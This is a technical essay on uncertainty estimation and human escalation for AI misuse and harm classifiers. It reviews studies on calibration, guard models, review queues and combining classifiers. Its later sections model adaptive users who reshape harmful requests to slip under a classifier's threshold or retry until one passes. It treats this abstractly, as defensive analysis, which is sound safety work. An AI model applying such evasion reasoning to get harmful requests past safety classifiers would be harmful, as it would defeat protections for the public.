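*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and its reducible part as the amount by which new data is expected to lower that loss. X and Y each have an uncertainty of 0.76 by this measure. If unlimited training data would reveal the risk but not the truth, none of X's uncertainty is reducible, while 0.57 of Y's is.

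Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it and aleatoric if not. Part of the aleatoric uncertainty about a request may come from experts reading a vague policy differently. Labelling more examples then measures how they split but doesn't settle who is right. Aleatoric uncertainty may also come from missing context, as when a student and a criminal send the same words.

A human reviewer who can see the account's other activity may resolve the second problem. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic therefore depends on what the decision-maker can observe. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that extra features reduce aleatoric uncertainty only on average. In its example, learning that a property is a Park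 Avenue penthouse may move the predicted probability of a sale closer to 0.5. An account's history could likewise make a request that looked innocent more ambiguous.

Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, define the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as the expected gain in net benefit from using the correct risk model instead of the best current option, which may be the fitted model, treating everyone or treating no one. To estimate it, they bootstrap the model and take each refitted version in turn as the correct one.

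For 1,000 patients from the GUSTO-I heart-attack trial and a treatment threshold of 2%, the expected net benefit was 0.0478 for treating everyone, 0.0484 for the fitted model and 0.0489 for the correct model. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was therefore 0.0005, almost as much as the 0.0006 gained by using the fitted model instead of treating everyone. With all 40,830 patients, the EVPI fell below 0.00001.

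The EVPI is the value of learning the risk, averaged over all patients. Because the current model uses plug-in risks, the EVPI also includes any benefit that posterior averaging could provide without new data. As Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out, it excludes what doctors would gain from knowing which patients will die. In this sample, 6.7% of patients died, so treating exactly those patients would have a net benefit of 0.067. That is about 0.019 more than the fitted model's net benefit, and this gain is more than 30 times the EVPI.

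If misuse classifiers resemble this example, most of the value of escalation comes from the reviewer finding the truth, and the posterior mean is enough to decide when to escalate. An average can still hide a few requests like Y. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also advise caution with black-box models, because their many parameters make a wrong model more harmful. That warning applies to classifiers built from fine-tuned language models.

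### When reviewers cannot see everything

Human review capacity often limits how many cases can be escalated. According to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or about 4 million posts per reviewer per month.

When reviewers are scarce, an operator should rank requests by how much expected loss a review would prevent. With a perfect reviewer and the losses above, this is 19p for a request below the threshold and 1 − p for one above it. Reviewing a request with a 4% risk prevents an expected loss of 0.76, while reviewing one with a 50% risk prevents only 0.50, although the second looks more uncertain. The operator can refuse the second request at a fairly low expected loss, whereas allowing the first leaves a small chance of a very large one. As the queue grows, the operator can raise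 the minimum value for a review. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 narrows the range of risks sent for review from 1.1%–80% to 3.2%–40%.

Lykouris and Weng criticise the common practice of reviewing every post whose expected harm falls between two fixed cut-offs, for two reasons. First, the numbers of posts and available reviewers change over time, so fixed cut-offs create long queues at some hours and leave reviewers idle at others. Second, posts vary in severity. In their model, harm is a number, negative for healthy posts, and two posts with the same expected harm can differ in how much a review would help.

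Request X illustrates the second problem. Passing it has an expected loss 0.20 lower than refusing it (0.76 against 0.96). The difference is the same for a certainly benign request whose refusal would incur a loss of 0.20. A perfect reviewer reduces the expected loss by 0.76 on X but does not reduce it on the benign request. So even with a perfect reviewer, an operator who allows severity to vary needs both expected losses, not just the difference between them.

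Their algorithm sends a post to review when the weighted expected loss that review would prevent exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. They prove that its average excess loss grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays visible. Relying only on AI or sending every post to humans can make the loss grow in direct proportion to that time. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right.

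Reviews also produce training labels, so the posterior's spread can help identify which requests are worth reviewing for what they add to the classifier. Reviewing one uncertain request can improve decisions on thousands of similar ones. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a priority queue for posts where the confidence interval for expected harm extends clearly to both sides of zero, which means it is still unclear whether to keep or remove that type of post. The queue holds at most one post at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. A request like Y would suit such a queue, while a label for X would barely improve the classifier.

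### Predicting where a larger classifier will help

A second classifier also makes mistakes, so it helps only where it corrects the first. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, tested this with two safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3-1B and the larger Llama-Guard-3-8B. On the WildGuardMix benchmark, the small model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67, and the large model had 0.71. An ideal router that used the large model's verdict only where it was right and the small model was wrong would have scored 0.81, using that verdict for 5.3% of examples.

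The team trained a small network to recognise those examples from the small model's activations. Its F1 score averaged 0.50 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.35 for escalating whenever the small model's score was close to 0.5 (high entropy). Recalibrating the small model with temperature scaling lowered the entropy rule's F1 score to 0.26. Lee and colleagues note that even perfect calibration of the small model would not show where the large one is right. A posterior over the small model's parameters has the same limitation, since it describes what that model has yet to learn, which the large model may not have learned either.

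The better routing improved the final decisions only modestly. The average F1 score for detecting harm was 0.755 with the learned router and about 0.74 with the entropy rule, though the router was also faster. The router is a Bayesian neural network, but it draws only one set of weights per decision, so it does no averaging.

### A learned model for human escalation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a similar model to decide when a human should check a language model's moderation verdict. The language model answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" and states its confidence. A ridge regression then estimates the probability that the verdict is correct from this stated confidence, the probabilities of the most likely answer tokens and the two "inconclusive" flags. The system escalates the verdict if this estimate is below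 a cut-off. The flags also help determine the next step, since cases with missing evidence go to senior reviewers, while a gap in the policy can prompt the company to rewrite it.

The researchers put the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an undetected error. On a set of texts moderated by GPT-4o mini, they report that their method cost $38, compared with $132 for the best simple rule and $127 for always trusting the language model. Their method escalated 148 verdicts, while the simple rule escalated 331.

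However, their cost formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It correctly leaves the error out of the missed errors, but then also subtracts the error's cost from the total. The test set contained 150 errors, which puts the cost of each at about $0.85, and the reported scores imply that the learned model caught about 100 of them. Counting the benefit once raises the learned model's cost to roughly $125, almost the same as always trusting the language model. The best simple rule would cost about $225, so the learned model still reduces the cost by about 45%, instead of the reported 71%. For the other six language models tested on these texts, the same correction gives costs of roughly $130 to $170, so always trusting the language model would have been cheaper.

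Reviews reduce total loss so little here because each review adds a large loss of its own. If that loss is 0.64 times the loss from an error, a review is worthwhile only when the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. The double counting lowers this threshold to 32%, which makes far too many reviews look worthwhile. Escalation would compare much more favourably if an error carried 19 times the loss of a false refusal and a review added little loss.

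Bachar and colleagues use a single estimated probability of error and assume that reviewers always correct mistakes at a fixed cost. Under those assumptions that probability is enough, as in the three-action calculation. But Bachar and colleagues penalize both kinds of error equally. An operator who cares more about misses would also need to know which verdict the language model gave, because a 4% chance of error matters much more after "harmless" than after "harmful".

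### A review category without a reviewer

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a system derives uncertainty from a single plug-in prediction. The system classifies prompts in Bangla, including dialects, informal spellings and mixtures with English. A logistic model fitted to 1,664 prompts assigns probabilities to three labels: unsafe, safe and safe-sensitive, which covers harmless questions on delicate subjects. The system refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Of the remaining prompts, it marks for review those whose highest probability is 0.55 or less and allows the rest.

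The rule measures how far the most likely label is from certainty. Suppose a prompt gets 0.05 for unsafe, 0.50 for safe and 0.45 for safe-sensitive. The system marks it for review, although the model gives it a 95% probability of being harmless. Another prompt gets 0.42 for unsafe, 0.56 for safe and 0.02 for safe-sensitive, and the system allows it without review despite a 42% probability of harm. The rule also cannot distinguish X from Y. If the model gave each a 4% probability of being unsafe and a 96% probability of being safe, the rule would allow both.

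No human reviewed any prompts in the experiments. Prompts marked for review received a fixed refusal or a request for clarification, as refused prompts did. The classifier recognised 88.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 55.2% for Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. It wrongly flagged 20.0% of harmless prompts, but TigerLLM-1B, a small Bangla model, failed to answer 39.3% of harmless prompts with the guard in place, up from 2.2% without it. Prompts marked for review probably account for much of the difference between 20.0% and 39.3%.

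Dialect speakers were affected most. With the guard, three of the four target models each failed to answer 73.3% of harmless dialect prompts, compared with 33.3% to 40.0% of those in standard Bangla, although the samples were small. Hassan and Hossain suggest that the guard treats dialect and irregular spelling as highly uncertain.

A Bayesian classifier might have the same problem with prompts in dialects that are rare in its training data. Escalating such prompts makes sense if someone can resolve the uncertainty. If "review" means an automatic refusal, escalating request Y has an expected loss of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for allowing it.

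## What has been measured on harm and toxicity classifiers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare posterior-mean and plug-in refusals in a deployed misuse classifier. An operator could easily run this comparison by scoring the same traffic both ways, setting each cut-off to the same false-alarm rate, and asking reviewers to label the requests on which the verdicts differ. The closest studies either average over parameters on other kinds of data, such as toxic comments and commonsense questions, or test harm classifiers but adjust their scores another way.

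### Toxic comments and a limited number of reviewers

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They tested it on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the news comments were toxic.

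The team compared the plug-in score from a single model with Monte Carlo dropout, averaged over ten runs, and with the average of ten separately trained models. They also tested SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which constrains a network's hidden weights and replaces its last layer with a Gaussian process. SNGP gets its uncertainty from a Laplace approximation, according to TensorFlow's *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP*. According to a comment in the layer's source code, displayed on Code Climate, the layer approximates the posterior mean by dividing the best-fitting logit by the predictive standard deviation. This is close to MacKay's formula.

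The table gives averages over ten training runs. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies after grouping comments by score. The ROC area measures how well the scores rank toxic comments above harmless ones.

| Classifier | Wikipedia: accuracy | Calibration error | ROC area | News: accuracy | Calibration error | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single BERT | 92.31% | 0.0245 | 0.973 | 96.28% | 0.0128 | 0.780 |
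| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.74% | 0.0198 | 0.973 | 96.71% | 0.0136 | 0.781 |
| Ten-model ensemble | 92.31% | 0.0235 | 0.974 | 96.25% | 0.0141 | 0.785 |
| SNGP | 92.33% | 0.0280 | 0.974 | 96.40% | 0.0070 | 0.770 |
| SNGP ensemble | 92.26% | 0.0281 | 0.974 | 96.33% | 0.0076 | 0.775 |

The differences are small. SNGP almost halved the calibration error on news comments but ranked them slightly worse than the single model. The ensemble ranked them slightly better than the single model but was no better calibrated. Accuracy is a poor way to compare these five classifiers, because one that passed every news comment would be right about 97.5% of the time, more often than any of them.

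Dropout increased accuracy by 0.43 percentage points on both sets of comments but barely changed the ROC area, so it moved some scores across the cut-off without ranking the comments much better. An operator could probably have got most of this gain by moving the single model's cut-off.

SNGP looks much better when the models are trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to comments that a model already classifies easily. On Wikipedia comments, its calibration error was then 0.008, compared with 0.149 for the single model. Laplace averaging probably doesn't explain this difference, because the single model's scores were already too close to 0.5 on both sides, and averaging over a symmetric posterior moves scores even closer. The ten-model ensemble, which also averages, had an error of 0.154. SNGP's advantage probably comes from its other changes to the network, so testing the effect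 of averaging alone would require comparing SNGP with its own plug-in score. SNGP was slightly less accurate than the single model (94.55% against 94.76%).

Two equally accurate classifiers can flag different comments because they can make different errors. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that language models fine-tuned for moderation often disagree, even on texts that human annotators unanimously agree about. The models disagreed more on texts targeting some social groups than others. Averaging over many trained models would make verdicts depend less on which model a company happened to keep. We can't tell how many verdicts would change from the averages in Kivlichan and colleagues' results.

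### How much the review rule mattered

Kivlichan and colleagues also simulated human reviewers who could check between 0.1% and 20% of comments and never made a mistake. One rule sent them the comments with the highest toxicity scores. The other sent those with the largest p(1−p), where p is the score, so that comments near 0.5 came first. The accuracy of the combined system is

accuracy of the classifier + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments that the classifier got wrong

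If reviewers see 1% of comments and the classifier was wrong about half of those, correcting the errors raises accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, which is more than any averaging method added to the single model in the table.

On Wikipedia comments, switching from the toxicity rule to the p(1−p) rule improved the combined system's ROC area by about 0.01, more than any change of classifier did. It also added over 30 percentage points to the share of reviews that corrected an error. But once reviewers could check about 2% of news comments, the toxicity rule found errors more efficiently, at least for models trained with the standard loss.

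Both rules use only the averaged score, so the experiment doesn't test whether logit variance identifies the cases where more information would help most. The p(1−p) rule also weights misses and false alarms equally, so it would be a poor choice for an operator for whom misses are far worse.

Little research has followed up on Kivlichan and colleagues' paper. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) describes it as the only earlier paper to focus on human oversight of toxicity classifiers. The 2024 system predicts how much annotators will disagree about a comment. It expresses uncertainty with conformal prediction instead of averaging over a posterior. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

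### Better calibration with the same accuracy

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* offers a cleaner comparison, because both scores come from the same trained network. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on commonsense questions, then averaged over a Laplace posterior for the fine-tuned LoRA weights. These are the results for four of the six tasks, with calibration error in percentage points:

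| Task | Accuracy, plug-in | Accuracy, averaged | Calibration error, plug-in | Calibration error, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small training set | 67.4% | 67.3% | 31.2 | 2.1 |
| Winogrande, medium training set | 73.4% | 73.4% | 23.0 | 7.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7% | 85.1% | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 78.9% | 16.1 | 6.4 |

Each Winogrande question has two answer options, and the model chooses the one with a probability above 0.5. Averaging over a symmetric posterior can't change that choice, so the theory predicts the constant accuracy on this task.

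With averaging, an operator who acted automatically only on answers with confidence above 90% would have sent far more cases to review. If the plug-in model was overconfident at every level, its mean confidence after training on the small set was 67.4 + 31.2 = 98.6%, so at least 86% of its answers must have been above 90%. After averaging, the mean confidence was at most 69.4%, so no more than about 49% of the answers could have been above 90%.

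Fitting a single temperature achieved much of the same improvement. When the researchers fitted one on a held-out fifth of the training data, calibration error on the small Winogrande set fell from 30.8 to 12.8 points. The Laplace average reduced it to 7.8 points when they tuned its prior on the same data, and it had a lower error than the fitted temperature on five of the six tasks. These measurements don't show whether averaging also improved the ranking, which is what an operator who re-tunes the threshold to a target rate would need.

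The choice of prior strongly affected the results. A last-layer posterior reduced the error for the medium Winogrande set from 23.0 to 22.6 points with a prior chosen by marginal likelihood, and from 24.9 to 3.8 with a prior tuned on the held-out data. A developer who relied on the marginal likelihood, as Daxberger and colleagues recommend, might wrongly conclude that last-layer averaging has almost no effect.

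The multiclass version of MacKay's formula performed considerably worse than random sampling in these tests. The researchers suspect this is because the formula ignores the covariance between the logits of different answers. A harm score has only one logit, so this problem can't arise.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also found that Laplace averaging and temperature scaling improve calibration but not accuracy. Its own method, which makes the fine-tuned weights probabilistic, was on average 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the Laplace version, with about the same calibration error (5.0 against 4.8).

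Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, tested Bayesian fine-tuning on newer models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, the plug-in model and two leading Bayesian methods had nearly the same accuracy, and temperature scaling was competitive on every measure of uncertainty. The team concludes that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use it to fit a temperature.

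They also varied the amount of training data for Winogrande. The Bayesian methods gave better probabilities when the training set was small, but the differences between methods shrank as it grew. This matches the estimates of logit variance for misuse classifiers, which were small for familiar requests and large for a new category of harm with few examples.

In another experiment, the team used each method to choose which examples to label next. The Bayesian methods picked examples on which the sampled models disagreed, while the others picked those with the least certain predictions. Most of the Bayesian methods ended up with better probabilities than the plug-in model. The Laplace version did not, perhaps because its curvature estimate was poor with so few examples. It also needed far more memory than the other methods. These results support using posterior spread to select requests for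 labelling, but they don't support using the Laplace approximation to do this when the classifier is a fine-tuned language model.

### Overconfident safety classifiers

Measurements on harmful requests show plenty of overconfidence, but they don't show that uncertain parameters cause it. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Hu asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag each item, and took the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence.

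All six models were overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.126 and 0.368. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. This cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any label at the 0.5 cut-off.

At other thresholds, the same correction would change many decisions. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. Dividing the logit by 9 turns a harm score of 0.99 into 0.62, so an operator who kept a probability threshold of 0.9 would no longer flag that item.

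Parameter uncertainty is unlikely to explain temperatures this high. MacKay's formula divides the logit by 2.7 only if σ is about 4, and by 9 only if σ is about 14. Both values of σ are far above the bounds for familiar requests, even for the single-layer probe. The models in Hu's test also had no parameters fitted to the benchmark's labels, so there was no posterior of the usual kind to average over. A temperature fitted to labelled data corrects for overconfidence from any cause, whereas posterior averaging corrects only for the part that comes from uncertain parameters.

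Neither method fixes a classifier that strongly favors flagging or not flagging. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of benign items but missed 54% of harmful ones, even though it had one of the lowest calibration errors. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt, the dominant type of error reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. A posterior over the parameters would not cover uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt.

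Sending the half of the items with the lowest confidence to reviewers reduced the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from about 32% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. Temperature scaling can't improve these figures because it keeps the items in the same order. A posterior mean might improve them, but Hu did not test one.

Hu also tested four purpose-built safety classifiers, or guard models. On average, they had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose models. Their mean calibration error was 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models, on benchmarks that did not overlap with the guard models' documented training data. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. An earlier study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu et al., 2025), examined nine guard models on twelve benchmarks.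 According to Hu, it also found overconfidence and tested remedies including temperature scaling.

Training can also improve accuracy while worsening calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 500 examples from a moderation dataset released by OpenAI. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary supervised training gave an accuracy of 88.1% and a calibration error of 3.9 percentage points. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts after written reasoning, gave an accuracy of 88.8% and a calibration error of 10.7 points. The researchers found that the final answer was as confident as the reasoning before it, so its probability was close to 1 even when the verdict was wrong. Such a classifier's uncertainty comes partly from which line of reasoning the model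 happens to write, and a posterior over its parameters would not capture that part.

### Averaging over possible answers

A safety score can be an average without being a posterior mean. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a partly written answer will turn out to be unsafe. The protected model finishes each opening 16 times, and a judge model labels each version safe or unsafe. The unsafe share is the training target for ProbGuard, a separate model that predicts the risk directly from the first few tokens.

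ProbGuard's target is an average over the answers the protected model might give, with all parameters held fixed. If 4 of 16 answers are unsafe, the target is 0.25, and more training data for the classifier would not make the outcome more certain. ProbGuard's score comes from one set of fitted parameters, so it is a plug-in estimate of this average.

Across three protected models and three datasets, ProbGuard reportedly improved calibration, reducing the average Brier score (the mean squared gap between prediction and target) by 79.6% compared with the best alternative. On one dataset with Qwen3-8B as the protected model, its score was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the best alternative.

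Most of this advantage probably comes from the training target. ProbGuard normally receives the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step, but a version that received token-based input instead scored 0.016, almost as well. Many of the competing classifiers were designed to judge the text they were given and had never been trained to forecast the rest of an answer. The same judge model labelled the training and test targets, so the scores would not reveal any systematic errors it made. The judge model was wrong on about 6% of separately labelled answers.

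Huang and colleagues found that averaging over 16 answers instead of 128 changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict for 3.6% of openings, and averaging over 8 changed it for 5.6%. Operators who compute a posterior mean by random sampling face a similar problem. For a request with a mean logit of 0 and σ = 1, the average score over ten random sets of parameters has a standard error of about 0.07. Sampling noise alone would therefore push some requests across a nearby threshold. Quadrature avoids that noise when the logit has a normal posterior.

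### Averaging two different classifiers

The closest result from a production system comes from Anthropic's combination of a linear probe with a fine-tuned language model. Before deploying it, Cunningham and colleagues compared several classifiers and pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain CBRN information. They set the thresholds so that each classifier or pair refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, which prevented a pair from looking better merely by refusing more.

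Together, the probe and the small external classifier let through the fewest successful attacks and did substantially better than either alone. Combining two external classifiers of different sizes helped less and took more compute. The probe and the external classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than the two external classifiers did, which is consistent with their errors being relatively independent. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. However, equal weights were nearly as good as the best ones, so this tuning probably added little.

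Because the cut-offs were rate thresholds, this gain must come from a better ranking. But it is weak evidence of how much a posterior mean would gain. Different versions of one probe use the same activations and learn from the same labels, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. In Kivlichan and colleagues' experiment, averaging ten BERT models improved the ROC area by only 0.005 on news comments and by less than 0.001 on Wikipedia comments.

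Averaging logits, as Anthropic does, can give a very different harm score from averaging probabilities when the classifiers disagree strongly. If one classifier gives a request a logit of −6 and another gives it +2, the equally weighted average is −2, which is a harm score of 0.12. The corresponding probabilities are 0.002 and 0.88, which average 0.44. An operator with a probability threshold of 0.3 would refuse the request if it averaged probabilities but not if it averaged logits.

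Averaging logits gives a very confident classifier more influence than averaging probabilities does. Lowering the first logit from −6 to −10 would reduce the combined score from 0.12 to 0.02, but the average probability would stay at 0.44. The two methods can also rank requests differently. If both classifiers give another request a logit of −1, its score is 0.27 either way. It ranks above the first request when the operator averages logits and below it when the operator averages probabilities, so the choice of method can change which requests are flagged under a rate threshold too.

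The right way to combine scores depends on why they differ. If two classifiers detect independent signs of harm, the correct total is the sum of their logits minus the logit of the overall rate of harm, which both scores already include. This total ranks requests in the same order as the equally weighted average of the two logits. Samples from a posterior are alternative estimates of the same risk. Adding their logits would count the same training data many times, so the right summary is their average probability.

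The probe and the external classifier are somewhere in between, since they have different inputs and methods but similar training data. Because the probe was trained with a weighted loss, its logits may also not be true log-odds, which makes an average of the two probabilities hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues compared only weighted averages of logits, so their results don't show whether averaging probabilities would have stopped more attacks at the same refusal rate.

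## Users who adapt to the classifier

The clinical argument for the posterior mean assumes that decisions don't change the population. Most users write their requests without thinking about a misuse classifier, but some who want help with something harmful choose their requests with the classifier in mind. Among these users' requests, the fraction that are harmful at a given score depends on what the operator does with that score.

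### A score band that attracts users

Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 requests a day a harm score of 1%, and the score is correct, so 100 of them are harmful. A miss does 49 times as much damage as a false alarm, which puts the probability threshold at 2%, so the operator allows all 10,000. Then 400 adaptive users learn what kind of request passes, and each sends one harmful request a day rewritten to score 1%. Now 500 of the 10,400 requests with that score are harmful, so their true harm rate is 4.8% although their score is still 1%.

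Since 4.8% is above the threshold, the operator seems to have good reason to refuse the band. Whether refusing it helps depends on what the 400 users do next. Some may find another band that passes, while others may give up because a request altered that much would no longer get them what they want. The table counts a false alarm as one unit of loss.

| Policy for the band | Adaptive users who still get through | Total loss |
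|---|---|---|
| Pass | 400 | 24,500 |
| Refuse, and none find another way | 0 | 9,900 |
| Refuse, and half find another way | 200 | 19,700 |
| Refuse, and nine in ten find another way | 360 | 27,540 |

Refusing is better only if fewer than about 74% of the adaptive users find another way. An operator who knew the true rate of 4.8% exactly would still need to know what share of these users find another way before deciding whether to refuse.

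Retraining on recent traffic doesn't solve the problem either. Once the operator starts refusing requests in the band, the adaptive users stop sending them and the harm rate there falls back to 1%. If the classifier is retrained on that traffic, its scores will justify allowing requests in the band again, and the adaptive users will return when the operator does so.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed a cycle of this kind in simulated spam filtering. Their standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages and blocked 2 of 2,412 legitimate ones. After simulated spammers altered their messages just enough to get through, it missed all 481. A filter that anticipated the alterations missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. For each message, it added the probability that a spammer had written it unaltered to the probability that a spammer had altered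 another message to produce it. This result is optimistic because the second filter was given the exact penalty the spammers assigned to each alteration and the rule they used to choose alterations. When both sides kept adapting, they never reached an equilibrium. The filter's performance alternated between two levels because each retraining stopped the latest alterations from working but let the previous ones work again.

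### The best threshold as the solution of a game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem in two steps. The operator publishes a classifier, and then each person changes their features if the gain from a better outcome exceeds the effort or expense of changing them. The best classifier makes the fewest errors after everyone has responded, and it can differ from the one that is most accurate on the original data.

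With a single harm score, the operator can offset adaptation simply by lowering the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5%, a logit of −2.9, and any user can lower a request's logit by up to 1 before the effort outweighs the benefit. The operator can then lower the threshold's logit by 1, which moves it to 1.9%. Users whose requests originally scored between 1.9% and 5% will adjust them and pass, while those whose requests scored above 5% cannot lower them enough. If everyone responds in this way, the decisions are the same as they were before anyone adapted.

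Most benign users won't adapt, because they don't know or care where the cut-off is. The lower cut-off therefore refuses those who score between 1.9% and 5%, and the operator has to weigh these false alarms against the misses prevented. Some benign users do reword a refused request. A toxicologist might add missing context, for instance, which makes the request easier to recognise as harmless. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) covers a related case, in which people can improve their true standing as well as their apparent one. With one feature and a cost proportional to the change, the best threshold lies between the ordinary one and the one for pure manipulation.

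Bayesian averaging also lowers a cut-off of 5%, but the amount depends on σ, which reflects the training data and does not measure how far a user can change a request. Lowering the cut-off by a full logit requires a σ of about 1.4, whereas the bound for familiar requests scored by a small last layer was 0.22.

Hardt and colleagues found that their method beat a standard classifier on review spam from a Brazilian social network, even when users gamed it only a little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. They also proved that for general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the same game as a special case of a wider problem, in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives.

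Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out that wider problem. They distinguish a stable model, which retraining would leave unchanged, from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about. Their example is a biased coin whose bias responds to the forecast. Take one version of it, in which the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5:

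| Forecast of heads | Resulting probability of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (ignores the response) | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| 0.75 (stable) | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.83 (optimal) | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is perfectly calibrated, but the optimal one has a lower error because it makes the coin more predictable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) examines the general case and also distinguishes forecasts that match the outcomes from forecasts that are good choices. A posterior mean fitted to past traffic corresponds to the first row. It correctly averages over the operator's uncertainty about the old coin.

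Refusals usually produce feedback of the opposite sign, since refusing a band drives harmful requests out of it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. A hard cut-off easily violates the last condition, because moving it slightly past a band can make all 400 adaptive users leave at once.

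An operator who can't find a good fixed rule for the band might refuse requests at random. Suppose the adaptive users have no other band to move to, and a refusal hurts them as much as a pass helps them, perhaps because it puts their accounts at risk. Refusing slightly more than half of the band's requests then keeps them all away. The expected loss is about 7,400, compared with 9,900 for refusing everything. Dritsoula et al. (2017) analyse randomised rules of this kind in a game where the defender weighs detected attacks against false alarms and normal users don't change their behaviour.

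Escalation does even better if the loss per review is small. With a perfect reviewer and a loss of 0.2 per review, adaptive users gain nothing by entering the band, and reviewing the remaining 10,000 requests adds up to a loss of 2,000. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) supports this in a simple model with a linear classifier and evenly spread users. It reports that a decision-maker who may leave cases undecided tends to do so more often when the people being classified are strategic.

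### Repeated attempts

Random refusal deters only users who lose something when refused. If users can retry without penalty, what matters is the chance that at least one try gets through. Suppose a harmful request passes 1% of the time under the plug-in score and 0.7% of the time after averaging, and that tries are independent. Over 100 tries, the chance that at least one passes is about 63% under the plug-in score and 50% after averaging.

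| Tries | Chance of at least one pass, plug-in score | Chance of at least one pass, averaged score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 300 | 95% | 88% |

Averaging prevents 30% of the misses among users who try once, but only about 8% of the eventual successes among those who try 300 times. It also raises the average number of tries a persistent user needs to succeed from 100 to 143. Suspending accounts after ten refusals would prevent far more successes with either score, provided that users could not open new accounts.

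Independence is a strong assumption, because variants of one request share many of the features that the classifier misjudges. In the extreme case, all variants get the same verdict, so the chances stay at 1% and 0.7% however often the user tries. In a more realistic case between these extremes, one harmful project in ten might fall in a weak spot of the classifier, where each try has a 10% chance of passing, while the others never pass. The average chance per try is again 1%, but after 300 tries only about 10% of the projects have succeeded.

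In that case it matters how averaging achieves its 30% reduction. If it lowers the chance in every weak spot from 10% to 7%, the success rate after 300 tries is still 10%, but if it completely closes three in ten weak spots, the success rate falls to 7%. The pass rate per request is the same either way, so an operator who measures only that rate can't tell whether averaging has stopped any persistent users.

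*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that when language models get many tries at each problem, the average success rate across problems approaches 100% slowly, following a power law, if enough of the problems have a single-try success rate close to zero. An operator who extrapolates from one average pass rate, as though every request had the same chance, will therefore overestimate how many users eventually succeed. The operator may also underestimate the damage from each success, because a deterministic classifier gives identical requests identical scores, so a request that passed once will pass again until the operator changes something.

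*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a modest set of test queries to the much larger number in deployment. The method accounts for an increase in the number of queries, but not for the different kinds of queries that users send as they adapt.

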